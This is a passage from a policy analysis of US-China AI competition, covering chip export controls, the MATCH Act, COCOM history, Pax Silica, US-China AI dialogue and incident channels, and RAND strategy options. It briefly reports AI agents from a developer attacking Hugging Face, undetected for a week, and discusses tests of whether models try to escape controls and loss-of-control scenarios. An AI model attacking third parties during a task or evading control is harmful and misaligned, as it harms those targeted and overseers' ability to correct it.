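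CSIS claims that neither country can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of sensitive exports. This claim seems too strong, because the Dutch rules are national measures. But acting alone is politically harder, and Wassenaar helps little because Russia is a member and can block new controls.

The allied rules still leave gaps. Washington restricts sales to particular Chinese factories as well as sales of particular tools, and forbids Americans to help those factories, but ASML has been able to keep selling many DUV machines and maintaining those already in China. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that China's chip factories now hold at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to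 40 percent in 2024, probably in part because buyers expected tighter rules.

### Pressure through the MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give allied suppliers 150 days to match American controls, including a ban on selling China any immersion machine. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their exports, covering any foreign machine that contains a controlled American part or even a chip made using American technology, which includes practically every modern machine.

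The act was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Negotiators had softened a ban on servicing restricted machines to a requirement to get American permission. The House version gave allies a deadline of 240 days, and the Senate version gave them 150.

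Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the US bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The European Union had also objected.

Supporters of the MATCH Act have a good argument for ending servicing as well as sales. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) points out that DUV machines need constant servicing by ASML. A sales ban would leave the existing 340 machines running, but their output would fall without service. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40 percent of the chips made by SMIC, which uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI chips, are already usable, compared with the usual 80 percent.

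A full ban on servicing chipmaking machines could also backfire. Chinese firms might hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and learn to copy them. Older chips for cars and appliances would become scarcer, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips. Requiring permission seems better than a ban, because Washington and The Hague could allow work on machines that make car chips and refuse it at factories that make AI chips. They would need to know which chips each factory makes, and BIS, which would run the system, has lost many of its experienced negotiators, according to CSIS.

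### What held COCOM together

The closest precedent is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Officials met weekly to run it, according to Michael Mastanduno's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). It was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members, eventually 17, cooperated because they feared the Soviet Union and, at first, because they needed American aid. Bown (2023) writes in *The Return of Export Controls* that this dependence gave Washington disproportionate influence over the list of banned goods. By the 1980s Europe and Japan had recovered and wanted to shorten the list, which Washington wanted to extend.

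The best-known violation began in 1980, when the KGB sought equipment to make large ship propellers. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine supplied the milling machines, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied their computer controls. The companies misdescribed the equipment to get export licenses. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the suppliers updated the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines, which NATO found harder to track.

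COCOM's own procedures did not catch Toshiba Machine's sale. Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the trading company that arranged it, reported it years later. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about $16,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law let the United States punish foreign companies that broke COCOM's rules. But Congress weakened the sanctions on Toshiba, whose products many American companies needed.

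The episode suggests that an export control group needs members that will punish their own companies heavily, since a small fine won't deter a profitable sale. It also shows how American punishment can damage the alliance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) concludes that Washington's controls on its allies' exports created political crises, even though COCOM worked under very favorable conditions. The paper adds that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy couldn't make use of the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese firms absorb foreign technology and improve on it.

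Conditions today are worse in two other ways. The Soviet Union bought little from the West, while China still provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Allies also suspect, again, that Washington is protecting its own companies. Critics quoted in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) complain that Nvidia could keep selling advanced chips to China by handing over a quarter of the proceeds, while ASML would get no such deal. The defense bill would partly address this complaint by banning sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, though it appears to leave decisions about the H200 to the administration.

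### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June 2026. Pax Silica is a declaration, not a treaty. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes Taiwan as a participant that has not signed.

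On November 15, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits them to a common understanding of which technologies need protection and proposes five working groups. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. The signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan.

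Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, the Pax Silica declaration can't serve as an export control agreement. It is more useful for finding new sources of minerals and steering investment, though even there partners will want something in return. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests 20-year purchase guarantees for companies that build mineral refineries, and predictable immigration rules for Asian chip firms that invest in the United States.

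### Safety and security institutes

Ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 to develop common ways of testing models. Its members have run joint tests, but the network can't require a company to submit a model or block a release. Its emphasis has also changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network later adopted a name that refers to measurement and evaluation. Bilateral cooperation looks more substantial. This year, for example, the United States and Britain jointly assessed Kimi K3.

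### The Gulf and the threatened tax

In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026) reports that the campus includes a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 5 gigawatts could run about five million H100s, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of China's total at the end of 2025. These capacities are planned, and the first phase was only 200 megawatts.

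The Gulf states offer money, energy and fast construction in return for chips and a place in the industry. The United States gets computing capacity that American voters may not allow at home, but it takes on risks of theft and diversion. A future American limit on training would have to cover data centers in the Gulf too, or companies could move their largest training runs there.

On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He had not yet told his staff about the idea, and it was unclear how the government would enforce it, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had spent two months complaining about Google's plan to invest €13 billion in Finland.

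Keeping computing in the United States would make it easier to protect and regulate. But the tax would take away one of the main things Washington can offer its partners, and it is hard to reconcile with the Gulf deals and the administration's policy of exporting American AI. About three-quarters of voters in November's elections opposed a new data center in their own community, so companies that can't build abroad may not be able to build at home either.

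### What allies want

An allied government has reason to join export controls if

security gained + rewards + penalties avoided > lost sales + Chinese retaliation

Suppose, hypothetically, that an ally joining US export controls gains 3 in security but loses 9 in sales and 4 from retaliation. Washington would then need rewards or threats worth more than 10 to persuade it to join. Early in the Cold War, American aid provided much of this incentive, whereas the MATCH Act relies on threats. Threats cost less than aid, but they give allies a reason to remove American parts from their products, which would eventually end Washington's leverage.

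Allies risk retaliation from China. CSIS notes that after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China's response disrupted supplies as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. In new decrees, China also threatens foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

Allies also fear depending on the United States. Matan Chorev of RAND expects AI to frustrate middle powers' hopes of strategic autonomy because none of them has everything that frontier AI needs, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Superintelligence would make that dependence far more serious, yet allies have no say in whether American companies build it. They were also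 not party to the agreement Trump said he had made with Xi to negotiate "joint guardrails," which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported without further details.

### Common standards and joint development

Amodei has called for democracies to agree on safety standards and a common pace, which would give allies some say. Since American companies build nearly all the democracies' frontier models, the pace would depend mainly on American law. Allies could stop companies from moving abroad to escape that law and refuse to let unsafe models into their markets. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a shared standard could build on existing rules.

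A more ambitious idea is for democracies to build advanced AI together. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, have suggested as a model Intelsat, the international satellite consortium formed in 1964. The United States began with 61 percent of the shares, and its partners got votes and access to the network. In a joint AI project, allies could contribute money, researchers and secure supply chains in exchange for votes, guaranteed computing power and access to the finished system.

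Allies would want firm guarantees that the United States would keep sharing the technology. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own weapon. Washington also has reasons to hesitate, because every new partner adds people who could leak the technology, and American companies don't need allied permission to keep developing AI. The Dutch and Japanese have the most bargaining power because the United States needs their help with chipmaking equipment.

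### Whether an alliance would help a slowdown

Tighter equipment controls would give the United States only a little more room to slow down, and not soon. If China made half of its AI chips domestically by 2030 and the controls halved that output (both numbers are invented), its total supply would fall by a quarter. That would lengthen the American lead by a little over one month if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or about two months if it grows fivefold. The effect today would be smaller because China makes few advanced AI chips.

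An alliance could help a slowdown more by preventing companies from moving dangerous training runs abroad. It could also help obtain production records from ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, which a treaty with China would need to track new chips.

Beijing may see the alliance as containment. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, presents it as part of winning the AI race in remarks the Hudson Institute published as *Pax Silica*. If Chinese leaders believe the allies will restrict them whatever they do, they will see nothing to gain from accepting limits on AI. The MATCH Act as introduced supports that belief, because it lets an ally escape the American controls by adopting its own but gives China no way to earn relief by accepting verified limits. Allied controls would support a slowdown better if the allies agreed in advance which ones they would relax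 and what China would have to do first.

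## Talks and agreements with China

Every American strategy depends on an assumption about what China wants. Racing to build superintelligence makes the most sense if China is racing to build it too. A treaty requires the Chinese government to fear losing control of the technology, and managed competition requires it to accept some limits while American export controls stay in place. The public evidence doesn't fully support any of these assumptions.

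### What China appears to want

Beijing's clearest aim is to use AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. *The intelligent economy* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, gives driverless mining trucks, factory robots and smart vehicles as examples. China could do all of this with models several months behind the frontier.

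But a government can want both widespread AI and the best AI. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy for information technology, wrote in a May 2026 article translated by the newsletter Sinocism that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. Yu was writing about the frontier of AI and the competition there, well beyond applications such as mining trucks.

Chinese laboratories talk openly about AGI. In January, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next. Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said Chinese researchers can usually master a method within months once someone has shown it works, but too few of them take on problems that may have no solution (transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)). His description fits a country that is following the leader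 better than one about to pull ahead.

By November, Chinese companies were talking about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, they may automate AI research without expecting to lose control of the result.

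### The Qiushi article

Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article about an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

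Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the key term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which doesn't have to involve AI improving itself. The article doesn't call for slowing down.

The Party's press had published a similar warning in February, when People's Daily (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that training AI on human feedback, a standard way to teach it human values, would very likely fail with superintelligence. He said that a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without global cooperation, and that he preferred slowing down a little to rushing into disaster. China Daily used the headline "Better slow than sorry" for the English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026).

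These articles show that the Party lets people discuss loss of control in its most important publications, which it probably wouldn't do if its leaders thought the idea absurd or harmful. But we can't tell from them what Beijing would give up to reduce the danger. A government can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still decide, as several American companies have, that it can't be the first to stop.

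### Whether American companies created the race

Transformer argues that American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. While testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal in 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Scale AI and Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defense contracts. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described it as an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

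This is good evidence that companies spread the story and profited from it, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Transformer itself dates American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials and researchers who worried about AGI. Some of them came from organizations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

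Not all companies gain from the idea of a race. It helped to justify export controls that took away much of Nvidia's business in China, and Nvidia's former chief executive argued for selling China more chips. The industry probably did not invent the idea for profit, since it hurt the industry's most valuable company so much.

A better criticism of the word "race" is that it covers several different contests. China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI is not a plan to reach superintelligence first, and it could lead in factory robots without leading in frontier models. Qian finds that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for useful capabilities. The two countries are plainly competing over AI, but it is much less certain that China is racing to superintelligence. Anyone arguing that the US should sprint needs evidence of that race in particular.

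### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but a possible foundation for restraint elsewhere.

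Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject of AI talks. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reported that specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were. Officials discussed AI again at trade consultations just before Xi came to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

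The Washington summit produced the most concrete commitments so far. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel as part of an eight-point consensus. The two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

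The two governments did not quite agree on what to call the dialogue. The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referring to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". China used much the same name for the Geneva talks, so Beijing may see the new dialogue as a continuation of those talks.

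Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he did not explain what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

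Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same day that the leaders had also agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statement after the leaders met |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written, confirmed by both governments |
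| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Written, confirmed by both governments |
| November 10, 2026 | Exchange of methods for testing advanced models | Bessent's stated expectation |
| November 20, 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remark |
| November 20, 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remark |

The written commitments are mostly commitments to talk. The remarks go much further, but either government could later deny that it had promised anything.

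It is unclear whether the dialogue met by the end of November. The promised "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times. If so, the two governments may count that hour-long meeting, which also covered Iran and farm exports, as keeping the promise. Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10 that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Neither he nor Trump has pointed to a document from the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

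### Hotlines

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a tougher letter arrived before they had answered it. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963, and it began operating that August. They chose written messages because a leader could misunderstand a voice on a bad line or answer before thinking.

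The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

That message worked because it was quick and specific, Soviet forces could easily check it by watching the aircraft, and Moscow was reading its messages. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The equipment for a call already existed, so a new line will help only if Chinese officials have permission to answer it in a crisis.

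### Incident notification

Users of a hotline choose what to send, but incident notification commits each side to reporting certain incidents, so the two sides need to agree on a list. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September agreement left open what would count as an incident and what each side would tell the other.

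VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on which incidents might go on the list. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested break-ins by AI agents to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks and inform both countries' leaders quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems.

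Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until about a week after the attack peaked. If the agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have spent days investigating an American cyberattack before Washington could explain it.

An explanation also has to be believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance such an attack was deliberate, and that Washington would claim an accident after every real accident and after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The claim then lowers Beijing's suspicion only from 20 to 13 percent. Suppose Washington also sends technical records that it could always supply after a real accident but could fake after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. Beijing's suspicion then falls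 to about 2 percent.

Incident notification therefore needs engineers who can exchange and examine evidence as well as diplomats who can pass on messages, which is why Triolo wants dedicated technical staff. But the records that would best prove an accident might also reveal how a company's models work or where its security is weak. He thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect such information. Early warnings reduce the need for these records, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it before the victim noticed.

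### Safety methods and military limits

Exchanging safety methods could help the United States even if the two countries remain rivals, because a careless Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. Bessent hopes to exchange ways of evaluating models before release. Sharing a test for whether a model tries to escape its controls would do little to help anyone build a stronger model. Other methods are harder to share safely because they also make models more useful. For example, training on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

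Limits on military AI are very hard to check. No inspector could tell from outside whether a weapon's software requires human approval, and an army could change the software in minutes. The 2024 statement covers one rare decision that few people make, while Bessent's version covers every military decision that uses AI, from choosing targets to scheduling repairs. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour without studying any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless they know exactly which decisions people must make.

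Such a limit can still be worth having if each country would want it for its own forces anyway. Neither government wants a software fault to start a war. A shared definition of human control could also help commanders judge whether an unexpected movement by the other side's drones was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

### Misuse by third parties

RAND assessed US and Chinese incentives on each of the five national security problems that Mitre and Predd had identified. It found incentives for both conflict and cooperation on wonder weapons. It listed only incentives to cooperate on preventing amateurs from making weapons of mass destruction and AI systems from acting on their own, since a terrorist's virus, for example, would threaten China as much as the United States.

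Scientists from both countries have called for joint work on AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. In April, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in London and signed a statement on these risks. They warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's account of the meeting (2026). Bessent has also named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as a possible topic for the official dialogue, Yeni Şafak reports.

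The two governments could begin by warning each other about criminal groups and agreeing on which biological tasks a public model should refuse. They would soon face the harder subject of open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so an American negotiator would probably ask Beijing to restrict their release. China gains many of its foreign users through those releases, so Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a commercial motive behind the request.

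### The case against talks

Skeptics can make three main objections to talks. Talks can delay action, because officials who want a successful summit postpone sanctions that might spoil it. They can expose secrets, because each side learns what the other can do and what it fears when they discuss dangerous capabilities. And they can produce promises that nobody can verify, which a democracy with a free press may keep more faithfully than a one-party state.

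Chris McGuire of CFR, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, told VOA that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship can support at present. Some Chinese commentators are just as suspicious. They said Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

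Recent events weaken the first objection. The Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the prospect of a summit did not prevent a major new control. Delay will be more likely if the talks come to involve something Trump badly wants, such as an extension of the trade truce that ends on January 10. Officials can limit the danger of spying by deciding before the talks what to disclose.

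The third objection is right about large promises but mostly irrelevant to small ones. An unwritten understanding about guardrails does not justify slowing down a laboratory. A communication channel requires much less trust, because neither country gives up any capability by answering a message. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

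The best reason to build the channel now is that governments can't easily build one during a crisis. They need to know who will answer, in which language, with what authority and with what technical evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union learned this during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when a letter from Khrushchev took 12 hours to arrive, and they were fortunate to have time afterward to act on it. AI agents could do a great deal of damage in 12 hours.

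### How Beijing sees pacing

When Amodei proposed in September that companies should pace frontier AI development, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The complaint has some basis, because Amodei's plan relies on widening the democracies' lead, partly through tighter chip controls. To Beijing, the plan looks like a demand that China lose access to chips before negotiations that may never happen.

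Chinese officials have not rejected safety measures in general. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi said at the Washington summit that AI should always remain "under human control", though this does not commit China to any particular speed of development. Guo wants the United Nations, where China would help write the rules, to have the central role in AI governance. In WVIA's *Trump and Xi meet at moment of global consequence* (2026), Nanjing University professor Zhang Yun says that China is interested in safety measures but that the two countries mistrust each other's solutions.

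Beijing's objection may therefore be to slowing down on American terms. Washington could test this by offering to relax specific export controls in return for limits that inspectors could verify in both countries. The case for relying on a US lead would be stronger if China refused and weaker if it made a serious counteroffer. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

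## Choosing while the main facts are unknown

The US government doesn't know whether China would accept verified limits, how hard superintelligence will be to control, how soon somebody could build it, or how much a lead would be worth. It still has to choose a strategy, and continuing as before is one of the choices.

### How the best strategy changes with the facts

The comparison of cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium ranks these options under different assumptions about how hard AI is to control and how soon it could replace a remote worker at any important task. In cooperative development, governments regulate AI at home and by agreement, and help trustworthy developers build defenses, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread. In a bid for strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over the leading laboratories,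 formally or in effect, and tries to dominate. The table shows which option comes out best under each set of assumptions.

| Time left | Control is easy | Control is moderately hard | Control is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with strong rules, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
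| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If superintelligence were only a year or two away, a moratorium might be best even if controlling it were easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

These entries are judgments with no calculation behind them, and they assume that all three options are possible. In the same analysis, a moratorium is the hardest of the three to bring about. So when control is very hard and time is short, the recommended option is the one that governments are least likely to adopt and would have the least time to negotiate. The time left also depends partly on the strategy, since a crash program to win could shorten it from ten years to four.

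A government also doesn't know which box of the table it is in, and the best option for the most likely box may not be the best choice overall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government thinks control is 70 percent likely to be easy and 30 percent likely to be very hard. It expects a bid for strategic advantage to end in disaster 5 percent of the time if control is easy and 80 percent if it is very hard. For a moratorium, which might collapse, its figures are 10 and 30 percent. Overall, the bid for advantage has a 27.5 percent chance of disaster and the moratorium 16 percent. The moratorium is safer as long as the chance that control is very hard exceeds about 9 percent. This comparison counts only disasters, not the benefits of AI that a moratorium would delay.

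How easily a government can change its strategy also matters. Cooperative development can become a moratorium if regulators keep tightening the rules. A bid for dominance is much harder to abandon, because rivals the United States has tried to dominate will not trust its offer to cooperate. Governments could replace a moratorium with regulated development, but AI might then improve very suddenly if factories had kept making faster chips. The analysis considers a switch from a moratorium to a bid for strategic advantage infeasible. That seems wrong, since a collapsed treaty could easily lead to a race.

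### Freedom of Action

In September 2026 RAND proposed a strategy called Freedom of Action, which aims to preserve American geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival with control over its own future. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (Chessen, 2026) argues that every existing strategy relies on unresolved assumptions and can go wrong in its own way. Because the United States can lose options by committing too early or too late, the paper recommends spending now on the ability to choose a strategy later.

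In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes seven strategies that RAND describes. The assumptions and failures in the table are inferences from those summaries, and RAND's own list may differ.

| Strategy | What the United States does | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Leads AI development and suppresses rivals | A decisive advantage is possible and the US can keep it | A rival attacks first, or the winner loses control of its AI |
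| Co-development | Builds safe superintelligence with China and others, sharing compute and governance | Rivals can cooperate and check each other | A partner uses what it learns to build its own |
| Preparedness | Relies on voluntary commitments, phased release, outside testing and the ability to recover from incidents | Early incidents are small enough to survive | A company ignores its commitments, or the first big incident is too big |
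| Moratorium | Seeks a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | States can restrain themselves | A secret project succeeds |
| Deterrence | Halts its own frontier development and prevents or destroys foreign programs | Force and technology controls can stop rivals | An attack starts a war, perhaps after a false alarm |
| Continuity of society | Builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements that AI can't easily attack | Some people can stay out of AI's reach | The AI reaches them |
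| Acceleration | Lets markets and rapid trial and error make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it | A mistake leaves nobody able to correct it |

RAND groups the first three strategies as "coexistence" and the next three as "denial", and leaves acceleration by itself. Coexistence covers strategies as different as dominance and co-development with China because both assume that people can live safely alongside superintelligence. Under deterrence, unlike MAIM, the United States would give up its own frontier development as well as threatening everyone else's.

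The report identifies five uncertainties that should guide the choice: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's program. These aren't equally important. If people can't coexist with superintelligence, it hardly matters whether a decisive advantage is possible, because no country could benefit from it.

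Freedom of Action consists of four kinds of investment. The United States would fund AI safety, tools that preserve human control, and ways to share AI's benefits. It would develop ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad and to verify agreements. It would overhaul its national security institutions. It would also help citizens, companies and officials respond to AI, including with emergency plans for a crisis. The first two investments resemble the prerequisites in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), another RAND paper that Chessen helped write. It argues that a good outcome needs both a lasting arrangement between people and AI and enough stability among rival states to build one.

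Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. The comparison fairly describes the voluntary approach to safety at home, but it leaves out the chip controls and the talks with Beijing. Clark also isn't neutral, since his company wants mandatory safety rules.

Mazarr and Agachi's six strategies of November 2025 addressed a broader question. Mazarr and Agachi treated AI as an industrial revolution whose effects might take longer to appear than enthusiasts claim, and they wanted a strategy for the whole country as well as for the technology. Survival is much more prominent in the September report, Freedom of Action. Both papers favor preparing under uncertainty, but Mazarr and Agachi emphasize "no-regret" steps, which are useful whatever happens. Some of the investments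 in Freedom of Action are more like insurance, since equipment to verify a treaty may never be useful if nobody signs one.

Investing in resilience comes closest to being worthwhile however AI develops. RAND argued in July that the ability to recover from AI failures protects a company's profits and competitive position if things go well, and may determine whether organizations or even nations survive if things go badly. Good information about what AI can do is also useful under every strategy. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre calls avoiding technological surprise the minimum a government should do.

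### Options that expire

The obvious objection to Freedom of Action is that keeping options open is itself a choice, because laboratories keep building while officials prepare. Without any limit on the pace of development, the strategy could amount to accelerating AI while improving emergency plans.

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if

chance of choosing correctly later × chance that the option still exists > chance of choosing correctly now

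For example, a government that has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly today might have an 80 percent chance after two years of research. It should wait if the right option is more than 62.5 percent likely to still be available then. If the research would raise its chance only to 60 percent, the option would need to be more than 83 percent likely to still be available.

Reaching an agreement with China is one of the options that could expire. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two countries that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them develops AGI. Verification becomes less effective when both countries expect AGI soon, because little time remains to punish cheating.

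Suppose cheating gains a country 10 points and punishment takes away 4 points a year until AGI arrives. If inspectors catch every violation, punishment deters cheating as long as AGI is more than two and a half years away. If they catch only half, AGI has to be more than five years away. An agreement that would deter cheating in 2027 might therefore fail to do so in 2030, even if the inspectors were just as good.

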